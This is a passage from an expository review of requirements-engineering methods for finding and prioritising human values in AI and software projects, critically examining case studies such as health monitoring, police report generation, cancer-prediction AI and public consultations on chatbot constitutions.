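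Analysts first establish what the system should ordinarily do, such as detect a health risk, and which values are at stake. They record each value as a "normative goal", alongside the functional goals and those that determine how the system adapts to changes. They then break the goals down into tasks, which software translates into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that" and can include a deadline ("within") or an exception ("unless"). Lawyers and doctors can more or less read the rules, and a program can analyse them.

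The table traces one value through these stages. The last row is an invented test, added to complete the chain.

| Stage | Body-sensor example | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The patient's privacy and autonomy | Which values matter in this setting |
| Proxy | Consent | Whether consent is a good enough stand-in for those values |
| Norm | Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised | Which choices to offer the patient |
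| Rule | When partial monitoring takes effect, stop tracking vital signs outdoors | What partial monitoring excludes |
| Test | The system stores no outdoor readings later than ten seconds after the change | How much delay is acceptable |

The choice of proxy is easy to overlook. If a patient signs a consent form because she is afraid of annoying her doctor, she has consented, but the system has hardly respected her autonomy. A tester who checks only the last row will miss this.

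Mistakes can also creep in between words and logic. Silva Junior and colleagues define the consent goal in words as restricting monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised. Their formal version is

∀ s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s).

The formula means that, for every sensor *s*, if the patient has given full consent and *s* is not authorised, the system does not monitor *s*. But the restriction matters most when consent is partial, and in that case the formula forbids nothing because its condition is false. Other parts of the model deal with partial consent, so the system may still behave correctly. A search for contradictions would not reveal the problem, because a rule that is too weak doesn't contradict anything, so a person has to compare the formula with what it was intended to require.

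#### When privacy conflicts with safety

Searching for contradictions is useful when two rules each look reasonable alone. In one example, the system must notify a caregiver if a high-risk patient asks to stop the monitoring. Another rule blocks the notification if the patient asks for privacy and hasn't agreed to an escalation. If a high-risk patient makes both requests without having agreed to an escalation, one rule requires the notification and the other forbids it. An analyst might miss this in a long specification, but the software searches for such situations and reports which rules conflict.

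It can't determine which rule should give way. The analyst could write "notify the caregiver unless the patient has refused", which puts autonomy first and might lead to a patient's death. Or the analyst could write "respect the refusal unless the risk is high", which puts safety first but requires someone to define "high". That is the same kind of decision as choosing between the hospital's two alarm settings, but it also determines when the system may override a patient's wishes.

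Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish "hard" ethical constraints, such as safety, which are non-negotiable, from "soft" ones, such as privacy and autonomy, which allow trade-offs. This gives safety priority over privacy and autonomy from the start. Many people would accept that for an unconscious patient, but not for one who understands the risk and wants to be left alone.

The researchers tried out the negotiation on another conflict the software found. When a patient restricts consent while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve this. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and they removed the requirement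 that restricted outdoor tracking.

Silva Junior and colleagues count this as evidence that the method supports negotiation, and the method did lead to an agreement based on an explicit conflict. But the patient who withdrew permission for outdoor tracking is still tracked outdoors. Anonymity protects her from strangers who see the data, which is one part of privacy, but it doesn't give her the control that the consent goal was meant to secure. It may also reduce safety, since an alarm is of little use unless somebody can find out whose it is. No patient took part in the session, although the paper says that resolving such a conflict requires non-technical stakeholders. With a patient present, the group might have asked for different sensors or chosen another of the paper's options, which is to keep collecting data for the system's stability but suspend their use.

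### How much is left to intuition

Sutcliffe and colleagues write that values may emerge from ethnographic analysis, the close observation of people in their own setting, but that interpreting what those values mean for a design depends on the analyst's intuition and experience. They describe value sensitive design and value-based requirements engineering as attempts to offer more guidance, but think progress has not gone beyond case studies in a few areas. Sutcliffe helped design one of these methods, so he has no obvious reason to understate their progress.

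Some steps do not require a feeling for people. An analyst without one can still ask what widespread use of a system would do to people's character, or look up the signs of unspoken fear. A register can show that a value the company promised to respect has no requirement. Once analysts have written the goals, software can translate them into rules and find conflicts that an experienced analyst might miss.

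The claim holds up better for the step that Sutcliffe and colleagues had in mind. None of the methods has a rule for getting from the assistant's remark to the right scheduler feature, or from autonomy to consent. Friedman and colleagues accept this, writing that "no simple algorithm or checklist will suffice to guide effective practice". Cociancig and Heuer would like researchers to check their translations with more robust methods, such as comparing similar systems or showing mock-ups to designers. Mock-ups seem a good idea, but the people whose values are at stake should see them too, because even a patient who cannot say what autonomy requires of a body sensor can easily object to a screen that gives her no way to switch it off.

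Some of the remaining decisions should not depend on the analyst's intuition at all. For example, experience in writing specifications doesn't entitle an analyst to decide how much risk a patient may accept in return for privacy, because that is not a technical question. In value-based engineering, company leaders rank the values and stakeholders must broadly agree, while value dams allow even a small minority a veto. Both procedures still require judgement, but part of it moves to people with a better claim to exercise it.

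Descriptions of methods can't show whether experience improves analysts' judgement. Friedman and colleagues expect an expert to use a method differently from a novice, though the difference need not be an improvement. Spiekermann and Winkler want their value expert to have training in ethics and an aptitude for conceptual thinking, but they don't specify a number of years in the job.

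## Values methods tried in real projects

Researchers can learn more about a values method by applying it in a real project than by studying its instructions. In a case study, they examine one project closely. In action research, they also take part in the project, usually by trying to solve one of its problems with their own method.

Few such trials involve AI. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a review of value sensitive design in health-care AI. The reviewers screened 819 articles and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with the approach. For public services, *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025) reports limited evidence that participatory design, in which the people affected help shape a system, leads to responsible AI.

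### One method used in four ways

Thew and Sutcliffe have tried their value-based requirements engineering in several settings. In this method, analysts write down hunches about what stakeholders care about and then test them. Thew and Sutcliffe found early on that some terms in the taxonomy were hard to understand, so they built a website with explanations, sample interview questions and short scenarios. Twelve students who had just finished a requirements course and six professional requirements engineers explored the site and rated it on a seven-point scale. Both groups found it useful, though the professionals were slightly more critical of how clear the concepts and design advice were. Eight of the students did not understand "altruism". Such ratings can help to improve the website, but they don't measure whether people who use it understand their stakeholders any better.

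Four analysts then volunteered to use the method at work and were free to use whichever parts they liked. They kept diaries and discussed their experience with the researchers at the end, which in one case was after a year.

| Analyst's experience | Project | What he used | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier project as an analyst | Website for sharing information about research projects | Nearly everything, step by step | New interview questions; a dispute over biological samples went to the steering committee |
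| Five years | Data management for a European research consortium | Mainly the hunch list, before and after large meetings | Small-group sessions, so that shy newcomers could join in |
| More than ten years | Software for clinical trials | The hunch list, and the website's front page as a reminder | Data owners can see why someone wants their data, and can refuse |
| Nine years as a developer, but little requirements work | Tool for collecting research data | The hunch list, to prepare for tense meetings | Checks on the accuracy of the data |

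The least experienced analyst provides the best evidence that the steps can help. He suspected that scientists would not want to share information with rivals, so he added questions about this to his interviews. Most of the scientists were happy to share, partly because it would help novices design their first studies. If he had not written down his suspicion and tested it, he might have specified restrictions that few of them wanted.

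He also found that the project's funders regarded the biological samples they had paid for as public property, while the researchers feared that details of the samples would reveal unpublished work. The method has no rule for resolving this conflict, so he asked the steering committee to work out a policy.

The most experienced analyst found "comparatively little on the website that was new to me" and mainly valued the reminder to set aside time to think about values. All four wrote hunch lists, which record guesses about people before talking to them, but they had little else in common. The novices reread their interview notes with the list beside them, while the others used the method mostly to prepare for meetings. Writing the list was therefore the only step that was standard in practice.

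Three of the analysts found the full method time-consuming. The developer thought he was unlikely to keep using it because it was not part of his company's standard processes.

### Asking about a system that does not exist yet

Thew and Sutcliffe also applied the method themselves. One of them used it on ADVISES, a tool that academic researchers and public health analysts in Britain's National Health Service use to study problems such as childhood obesity. The inventors recruited two researchers and seven analysts through personal contacts, interviewed them and watched them work. The participants said collaboration was important, but they rarely shared details of their analyses and had little confidence in other people's abilities.

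The project therefore added role-based access controls. It also added a record of each analysis, which researchers could use to track their own work and public health analysts could use to share techniques. The participants negotiated the balance between openness and security among themselves, and the analyst used ordinary interpersonal skills to help them.

In ADVISES, people could talk about work they already did. The task was harder with SAMS, software that looks for early signs of dementia in the way someone uses a computer. According to *Discovering affect-laden requirements to achieve system acceptance* (Sutcliffe, Rayson and colleagues, 2014), a key challenge was to find out how users would react to emotionally charged events they had never experienced.

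In five workshops, 24 people aged 60 to 75 looked at storyboards of possible designs and discussed privacy, ethics and how a warning might affect them. The researchers also interviewed 13 people aged 67 to 89. Participants reacted only mildly to the storyboards, but they all worried about privacy, and most of those in the workshops would not have shared a warning with their doctor. Eleven of the interviewees were anxious about software monitoring them, and ten said they could not realistically imagine how they would react to a warning.

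The project added encryption, a button to stop the recording, and a rule against recording passwords or home banking. The researchers also reconsidered the wording of the warnings. The stop button gives users control, but someone who switches off the recording on bad days could hide the changes the software is meant to detect.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås et al., 2025) describes an 18-month study of a team developing software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Researchers had already tried to explain the model with established techniques, but the explanations did not satisfy clinicians at a Norwegian hospital. The team then tested a working version with these clinicians on nine infants. To avoid influencing treatment, it showed them each prediction only after they had decided what to do. The team asked for their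 feedback and chose what to develop before the next infant arrived.

The clinicians came to trust the system when they could use a simple graph to compare its predictions with their own assessments. They didn't need a detailed account of how the model worked.

The team discovered this requirement through prototypes and observation, without a taxonomy of values. That makes the other trials harder to interpret, because analysts who found a good requirement while using a values method might have found it anyway. But prototypes can't replace every conversation about values. For example, researchers couldn't reasonably send healthy people false warnings of dementia to see how they react.

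### Requirements that appear only after training

Some requirements are hard to find early because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried out the framework they present in *Requirements engineering framework for human-centered artificial intelligence software systems* (2023). It consists of a catalogue of questions and a notation for drawing the answers as diagrams. The catalogue's six areas are users' needs, the model, data, feedback and user control, explanations and trust, and errors. Both trials used only the first three. For one trial, they explain that the expert's time was limited and that they preferred to cover half the framework thoroughly.

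That trial concerned a system that sharpens 360-degree videos for virtual-reality headsets. The machine-learning expert who built it spent about eleven and a half hours, over four sessions, answering the questions, helping to draw the diagrams and checking them. The sessions showed that the training videos lacked variety, so the system might perform worse on scenes with a lot of movement or changing light. The original design also left out viewers' opinions of the picture quality, and the team decided to use their feedback in future work.

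Interviews at the start could not have produced some of the other requirements. The team learned only after training the model that memory limits restricted it to 20 frames per clip, that its collection of 360-degree videos was inadequate, and how much hardware it would need. Ahmad and colleagues mark the requirements that a team can settle before testing a model, such as who the users are and what kinds of scenes the data should contain.

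A phone app for people with type 2 diabetes brought similar surprises. The app predicts when users have been sitting too long and reminds them to get up. In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) went through the catalogue separately with the project manager, the data scientist and the software engineer. The team had found during development that the sensors gave different readings when people crossed their legs. The model also could not tell standing from walking until the developers increased its input from 27 sensor records per second to 128. The project manager learned of this change only from one of the diagrams.

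The catalogue also exposed a requirement the team could have set on the first day. Nobody had discussed whether it was worse to remind someone who was already standing or to miss someone who was sitting. The project manager thought false reminders were worse because annoyed users would lose interest in the app, so he or she preferred a model with high precision. But the data scientist had judged the model by its accuracy. Sitting was over-represented in the data, so a model could score well by classifying doubtful cases as sitting, which would produce the false reminders the manager wanted to avoid.

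This is the same kind of choice as setting the threshold for the hospital's alarm, and a catalogue is useful when it makes a team discuss that choice. However, the manager answered for the users. No one with diabetes took part in the sessions, and a patient might worry more about missed reminders, which could delay clinical progress. No one took part in the video trial as a viewer, either. Ahmad and colleagues write that their framework helped the video team to "fully understand the human-centered needs" of its project, but a machine-learning expert alone could not have confirmed that.

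### Who sets the priorities

PRE4AIM, a method from Utrecht University, brings in a wider range of people. Van Vliet, Westerkamp and colleagues tried it in action research at the Netherlands Police, on a prototype that uses generative AI to write police reports from transcripts of audio recordings (*Requirements Elicitation for Prototype-driven AI Engineering*, 2025). They held nine interviews with ten people, including an interrogator, software architects, a data scientist and advisers on law and ethics. Each interview included a demonstration of the prototype and questions suited to the person's role.

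The interviews had three phases. In the first, people responsible for the system's business value described their needs and concerns. The researchers then asked others about obstacles and opportunities, and finally about solutions. For example, one requirement was that a report should be able to link to the original recordings. Interviewees in the second phase suggested features for tracing statements to their sources, and someone in the third phase proposed doing this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts and the connections between them.

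The method yielded 23 requirements: nine functions, four performance requirements, eight other qualities and two constraints. All of them came from the first phase. Later interviewees raised serious problems. For example, they questioned whether the reports would be legally valid, and they mentioned a ban on sending data directly to outside companies, as the prototype did. Van Vliet and colleagues recorded privacy violations and bias under "obstacles". When the people who want a system are consulted first, protections for everyone else can look like difficulties to overcome rather than requirements. None of the ten interviewees represented suspects or witnesses, who have a strong interest in what is written about them in a police report.

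In a Dutch project for the care of older people, participants agreed on the values but disagreed about the requirements. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks older people how they are and looks for signs of decline. Four people represented the developer, professional caregivers and informal caregivers such as relatives. They agreed that the chatbot should respect autonomy, privacy, independent living and voluntary use. Each then divided imaginary dollars among 18 possible requirements. The developer gave nothing to an on-off button or to agreements about who could see the data, but caregivers valued both much more highly.

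No older person took part in that session. Twenty nursing-home residents, with an average age of 83, judged a mock-up separately. They ranked empathy first and transparency sixth among seven social qualities. Van Dijk and colleagues contrast this with the experts' concern about privacy, but privacy was not one of the qualities the residents were asked to rank.

#### Five experts and 184 requirements

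The largest of these trials was part of RadioVal, an international project to test AI that predicts from scans how well a patient's breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy. Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions*, report that 148 people, 40 of them patients or carers, took part in a survey, focus groups, workshops and interviews. The team wrote 218 requirements from what participants said, the project's grant agreement and the relevant regulations, and kept 184. It substantially revised 116 requirements or their priorities after the workshops, so the consultation had some effect.

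Five experts from the project then set the priorities. Each rated every requirement as "must have" (2 points), "should have" (1), "could have" (0) or "will not have" (−1), and the team took the average. All five agreed on 76 of the 184. They disagreed most about a requirement to prevent the algorithm from being biased between patients of different races. Three experts chose "must have" because such bias would be wrong. The other two chose "could have" because the training data lacked information about race, which would make the requirement difficult to meet. The average is

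(3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 1.2.

A "must have" needs at least 1.5, so under the project's rule this requirement becomes a "should have".

One group of experts judged importance and the other judged feasibility, and averaging their scores hides this difference. If developers can't check a tool for racial bias, a hospital might reasonably decide not to use the tool yet, rather than conclude that bias matters less. The scoring procedure is transparent and easy to repeat, but it didn't settle the dispute about values.

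No patient took part in setting the priorities, because the team had written the requirements in technical language. An expert who had worked with the patients earlier helped set them, to preserve the patients' point of view. A Polish organisation of young cancer patients had asked for information about further treatment and clinical trials, but this became a "will not have" because the project had no resources for it.

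Of the requirements from stakeholders, 32% became "must haves", compared with 86% of those from the grant agreement. A gap is unsurprising because a grant agreement is a contract, but the gap shows how much a project may have decided before it consults anyone.

### Who judged the results

In most of these trials, the people who assessed the method had either invented it or helped to apply it.

| Trial | Who applied the method | Who judged the result | Future users and other people affected |
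|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISES | One of the inventors | The inventors | Nine took part |
| SAMS | The other inventor | The inventors | Older people took part in workshops and interviews |
| Four analysts at work | The analysts | The analysts | Took part in the analysts' interviews and meetings |
| 360-degree video | The inventors and one expert | The inventors and the same expert | None in the sessions |
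| Diabetes app | The inventors and three team members | The inventors and two of those members | None in the sessions |
| Police reports | The inventors | The inventors | One interrogator; no suspects or witnesses |
| RadioVal | Project staff | Project staff | Patients and carers, but not when the experts set priorities |

The expert in the video trial knew nothing about the framework beforehand, which was a sensible precaution, but later became an author of the paper. Companies' reports also lack independence. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* presents a trial of the standard for ethical values through an interview with the head of requirements engineering at the consultancy that used it.

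People who invent a method know what it is supposed to reveal and can fill gaps in its instructions without noticing, so their success does not show that someone else could follow the same steps and reach the same result. In another elderly-care project, described in *Identifying human values from goal models* (Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues, 2023), five analysts looked for Schwartz's values in diagrams of existing requirements. The analysts, who all co-wrote the paper, first worked alone and then negotiated until they agreed on every label. They found 28 of his 58 values, but because they negotiated the labels, the final list does not show how much five separate readings would have differed.

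The experience of the four analysts who used value-based requirements engineering at work is better evidence, because they had not invented the method. But they had volunteered, and one joined because another had recommended it. They identified changes they had made while using the method, but Thew and Sutcliffe accept that nobody can know whether it caused those changes. Van Vliet and colleagues have a similar doubt about the police trial, where the participants' extensive knowledge could explain why the findings were useful.

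Even if a method leads analysts to new requirements, the finished system may be no better. Dantas and colleagues say their study shows that the process is feasible and has practical value, and that it is hard to link requirements decisions to clinical performance. As one sign of success, they report that a software library built with their process has about 185 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars suggest that programmers like the library, but they don't show whether patients received better treatment.

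Thew and Sutcliffe say they lacked the resources for a field experiment comparing projects with and without their method. They also question whether the results of a controlled study would apply to industry, because researchers can rarely control conditions outside student exercises. This concern is fair, since a student exercise would not have included the funders' dispute over biological samples. But an exercise could have shown whether analysts who write hunch lists find more than analysts who spend the same time preparing in their own way.

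## Studies comparing ways to find values

Thew and Sutcliffe did not have the resources to compare projects that used their method with projects that did not. Other researchers have made smaller comparisons, mostly by having the same people look for values in more than one way. These studies show how much the values people name depend on how they are asked. None of them can show that a finished system served its users better.

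### Product roadmaps and ethical theories

*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) compared product roadmaps, an ordinary planning tool, with the ethical questions used in value-based engineering, the approach that Spiekermann helped to develop. A product roadmap is a plan of the features a product should gain over the coming years. The participants were 71 students on a master's programme in information systems in Vienna. Twelve planned an app that organises bicycle couriers for restaurant meals, and 24 planned a smart teddy bear. A year later, 35 others worked in 18 teams on a telemedicine system that a start-up wanted to build, giving 54 sets of answers in total.

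The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning. They then wrote a roadmap for a product, considering new technology, competitors and what customers might need. Several weeks later, they had six hours of teaching on ethics and analysed the same product in three exercises. These covered benefits and harms (utilitarianism), effects on people's character (virtue ethics) and personal maxims (deontology, or duty ethics).

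The researchers counted "value ideas", meaning ideas that named or implied a value. For example, they counted an idea about encryption as security. If a student or team repeated an idea in a later task, they counted it only the first time. The table gives averages per set of answers.

| Product | Value ideas in the roadmap | New value ideas in the ethics task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier app | 3.9 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
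| Teddy bear | 4.4 | 16.1 | 3.7 |
| Telemedicine | 7.7 | 18.9 | 2.4 |
| All three | 5.4 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The kinds of ideas also differed. About 62% of the ideas in the roadmaps concerned technical values such as ease of use, compared with 5% in the ethics task, where half concerned individuals. Participants mentioned no possible harms in the roadmaps but an average of ten in the ethics task, including exhausted couriers and children whose creativity suffers because they constantly play with a digital toy.

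Bednar's dissertation on the same data, *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023), also gives the total for each theory, including repeated ideas. The middle column below shows these totals divided by 54.

| Perspective | Value ideas, with repeats | New value ideas | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 10.8 | 9.3 | The widest range, including most of the economic values |
| Virtue ethics | 7.1 | 5.9 | 44 of the 47 virtues that came up |
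| Deontology | 5.5 | 2.5 | A few unusual values, such as self-care |

Deontology has a low count in the column of new ideas partly because it always came last. More than half of what students wrote under it repeated something they had already mentioned, and some of those ideas would have counted as new if students had started with deontology. The researchers chose the order after two pilot studies in which utilitarianism prompted the most ideas.

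#### Why the second task yielded more

Bednar and Spiekermann attribute the difference to the ethical theories. The study can't establish this, because the two tasks differed in several other ways.

Every student wrote the roadmap before doing the ethics task. This made the ethics task harder, because the rule about repeats excluded the obvious ideas they had already used. But by then the students knew the product, had had weeks to think about it and had received another six hours of teaching, this time on how to find values. These advantages may have outweighed the handicap. Bednar and Spiekermann advise caution about their statistical tests because they did not vary the order of the tasks.

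The ethics task also consisted of three exercises, while the roadmap was one. The ethics task's 17.8 new ideas average 5.9 per exercise, barely more than the roadmap's 5.4. But the number of exercises can't explain the whole difference, because the utilitarian exercise alone produced 9.3 new ideas.

The wording of the tasks probably mattered more. The roadmap instructions asked for product characteristics and the technical capabilities behind them. The ethics instructions told students to list harms and name the value behind each idea, so it is not surprising that this task produced more harms.

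In the second year, the telemedicine teams had to list everyone the system might affect before they began their roadmaps. Their roadmaps mentioned 3.9 groups of stakeholders on average, compared with 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear. Bednar thinks the new instruction might explain the increase, although the product was also different and the students worked in teams. If one instruction can more than double the number of groups mentioned, ordinary questions about harm might achieve much of what the theories did. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students to the three theories or to three ordinary questions, such as "Who could this hurt, and how?", with equal teaching time.

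The results also don't show that the students found the right values. Nobody had a list of the relevant requirements for these products, so Bednar and Spiekermann could not measure how effectively the students identified them. They argue that every value idea is potentially relevant, but accept that their measures leave out usefulness. They measured originality by how few other participants had the same idea, so a far-fetched idea could score highly.

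Students had to imagine the couriers, children and patients, which Bednar acknowledges as a limitation. Some of their ideas would surely have proved wrong, as did the novice analyst's suspicion that scientists would not share information. The students' ideas are best treated as hunches, and a few conversations with couriers would have helped to sort them.

The study supports the more modest claim that people who plan a product in the usual way may not write down any harms, and that a fixed set of questions gets them to write some down.

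#### What the students missed or ignored

None of the roadmaps contained an environmental value, and only 1.1% of the value ideas in the ethics task were environmental. The only example the researchers report is a greener city if bicycles rather than cars deliver meals. Nobody raised the electronic waste from smart toys or the emissions caused by AI functions. Bednar points out that all three theories traditionally centre on humans, but she and Spiekermann say the instructions could also be responsible. Either way, an analyst who relied on these questions would need to add one about the environment, but might not notice the gap, just as users of a list of values might not notice what it omits.

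After the roadmap and after each ethical analysis, the students also said whether they would invest in the product. For the courier app and the teddy bear, the share who would invest fell from around 90% after the roadmap to between 50% and 60% at the end. All 18 telemedicine teams identified possible harms, but the number that wanted to invest rose from 13 after the roadmap to 15 at the end, when they could take their own improvements into account. Six of these teams wanted to invest every time they were asked.

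One team listed 11 harms and eight benefits when it considered people's character, and still decided to invest. It mentioned privacy and the quality of the service, but did not explain why possible damage to patients' trust in their doctors mattered less. Other teams ignored their analysis and wrote about a revolution in health care. Bednar calls this a bias towards new technology, and suspects that a lively presentation by the start-up's chief executive contributed to it. But two teams consistently refused to invest, mainly for commercial reasons, and paid just as little attention to the benefits they had listed.

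Some teams weighed harms against benefits, but often by counting them. Counting treats every item as equally important, which is the same mistake as choosing the hospital's alarm setting by its accuracy. A longer list of values doesn't help, and may make the problem worse if the additions are trivial.

In 2021, Bednar and Spiekermann gave the courier app to 31 new students, each of whom wrote a roadmap and then used only one theory. The number who would invest fell from 21 to 10, then rose to 28 when the students could assume that their own improvements had been made. Since each student used a single theory, an earlier analysis could not have influenced a later one. Bednar concludes that deontology is the most critical perspective, because only two of the eight students who used it would invest in the original design, compared with four of 11 for utilitarianism and four of 12 for virtue ethics.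 The groups were so small that one more "yes" from the deontology group would have made it the most favourable of the three. Because all 31 students still wrote the roadmap first, the follow-up could not show whether the theories or the order explained the longer lists of values.

### The same person's values in three descriptions

*Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of asking people about their own values, whereas the Vienna students had looked for other people's. The study was part of a project to develop software that helps people negotiate job contracts, so the researchers were particularly interested in values at work.

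Six people spent a week photographing whatever they considered important in their working and private lives. They uploaded the pictures and tagged them with words that expressed values. The day before the interview, they filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory of values. It describes imaginary people, such as someone who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person. The ratings yield scores for ten broad values. In the interview, the participants explained their photographs. A researcher later listed each participant's main values, considering how often a value came up, in what context, and whether the participant smiled or frowned.

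One participant was a 53-year-old senior manager at a consulting company, with two adult children. These are his results:

| Method | Who chose the words | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The questionnaire's designers | Hedonism, self-direction, benevolence, universalism |
| Interview | The researcher | Fun and team spirit; results, recognition and pride; organisation and efficiency; relaxation and health; supporting family and colleagues |
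| Tags | The manager | Fun (three times), results and proud (twice each), recognition, team spirit, quality time, being available, set goals, rest, and several others |

All three methods picked up his love of fun. The interview and the tags also suggested that he cares about results and recognition. The questionnaire has a category for this, achievement, but it was not among his important values there. If developers had relied on the questionnaire, their negotiation software might have helped him ask for more freedom but not for a promotion.

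The interview and the tags agree, but they are not independent because both are about the same photographs. He also chose what to photograph. The study could not establish which description was right. Perhaps the questionnaire captured what he believes in general, and the photographs what filled his week.

Another participant's questionnaire ranked power fourth among his values, but power did not appear in his tags or interview. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) was important in four of the six questionnaires, but it hardly came up in the photographs or the conversations about them, except when the manager mentioned being tolerant towards his children. Perhaps people like to think of themselves as caring about humanity, or perhaps such concerns are hard to photograph at the office. An analyst who used only photographs would probably have missed universalism, as the Vienna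 students missed the environment.

To compare the methods, Pommeranz and colleagues had to translate everyday words into the questionnaire's terms. They counted "fun" as hedonism and "freedom" as self-direction, and then found most of the values in all three sources. Much of the apparent disagreement was therefore about vocabulary. But the translation depended on the researchers' judgement, and it removed details that a developer needs. A developer deciding what to put in a job contract could use one participant's description of freedom as flexible hours and working from home, but not another's description of finally having a flat without roommates.

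An analyst can also misread a situation by not asking about it. The manager had photographed a traffic jam and tagged it as relaxing because it gave him time alone with his music. An analyst who had only watched him might have specified an app to get him out of the traffic.

Participants differed in which method they found easy. Four of the six said the questionnaire was difficult. Some struggled to find a single word for a picture, and two wrote sentences instead. Almost everyone could talk about what mattered at work, but few could connect it with a value, and hardly anyone mentioned a trade-off. One exception was a man who had given up a 20-minute commute for a job he would enjoy more. Requirements depend on such trade-offs, so failing to draw them out is a serious weakness of all three methods.

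Pommeranz and colleagues recommend combining several methods and letting people use the ones that suit them. They also consulted counsellors, who help clients reflect on their values, about how to design a tool for such reflection. The resulting guidelines are to avoid checklists but give enough guidance that nobody skips a necessary step, which amounts to a standard process with a choice of techniques.

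The study had only six participants, so it can show that methods sometimes disagree but not how often. In a later six-person study, *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, participants used AI-generated images instead of their own photographs to explore what well-being meant to them. The researchers report that the images brought out implicit meanings and deepened the discussion. Generated images spare people a week of taking pictures, but they may suggest associations that don't come from a person's own life.

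### Asking the public

In both studies, researchers decided which answers counted as values and what to call them. Two later projects tried to hand more of this work to members of the public, using procedures that anyone can inspect. Both later projects concerned how a chatbot should behave and used language models that are now old.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers built the constitution from statements that both groups supported.

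The public's constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The choice of whom to consult therefore changed about half of the content but had a much smaller effect on measured behaviour, though the tests may not have covered the situations where the two constitutions differ.

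Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed a different procedure called moral graph elicitation. They tried it with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply, and summarised the answer as a "value card". Participants then read short stories about someone who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. These judgements form a network called the moral graph, in which the values most people consider wiser rank highest.

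Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, which is attractive because it gives weight to relevant experience without an analyst having to decide who has it. However, people can be satisfied with a process that gets their views wrong, particularly if the summary of those views is well written.

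Neither procedure removed the organisers' judgement. They still had to make at least four choices:

| Choice | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | American adults with some familiarity with AI | American adults |
| What to ask | How an AI should behave in general, with sample statements to start the discussion | What matters in three particular conversations |
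| How to merge similar answers | Researchers combined statements and reworded them as training principles | A language model grouped similar cards |
| How to treat disagreement | Leave out whatever divides the two groups | Rank the values by which ones participants consider wiser |

The last choice affects the content most. Participants in the first project disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so the constitution did not take a side. If people were divided over the patient's privacy and the caregiver's warning, an analyst who adopted the same rule for the body sensors would drop both, and the developers would have to decide for themselves. The moral graph produces an answer here, but only if people who disagree about a value can still agree about which change of mind is wise.

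Companies have continued to consult the public since then, but they still make the final decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The respondents mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected others. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its model Claude, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

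## Experiments on analysts' experience and method

Several researchers have tested whether experienced analysts find more than beginners, either by giving analysts problems with known answers or by counting what they produced.

People in the field generally believe that experienced analysts are better at defining requirements. Hickey and Davis write in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that analysts with extensive experience seem to be more successful at uncovering users' needs, and the 12 analysts who discussed values with researchers generally thought that practice varied with experience. If experience does help, a company without a reliable method can still get good requirements by hiring experienced analysts.

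### Interviews about batteries and text messages

The most detailed test is in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024). They ran 12 rounds of an experiment between 2007 and 2015, mostly with students on a master's course in software engineering in Madrid, many of whom had already worked in computing. Another 21 participants were attending a conference on requirements. These were quasi-experiments, because researchers can't assign experience at random and can only compare people who already differ in it.

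Participants interviewed a client, played by one of three researchers, in an open conversation of up to 30 minutes. In two rounds, a whole group interviewed the client together for up to an hour. Everyone then had up to 90 minutes to write a report. In eight rounds, the client wanted a control system for a battery-recycling plant, whose machines separate, shred, crush and distil in ways an outsider is unlikely to know. In the other four, the client wanted a text-messaging program, a familiar subject.

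The researchers had a list of 51 items for the plant and 54 for the messaging program. The messaging list included requirements (unread messages appear in bold), concepts (a contact) and processes (accepting a request). One researcher checked each report against the list and did not look at the participant's background until the scoring was complete. The score was the percentage of items the participant had found.

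Participants also reported their years of experience in interviewing, requirements work, software development and professional work of any kind. Aranda and colleagues used multiple linear regression to estimate how much the score changes with each extra year of one kind of experience while the other three stay the same. They had complete answers from 69 people for the plant and 29 for the messaging program.

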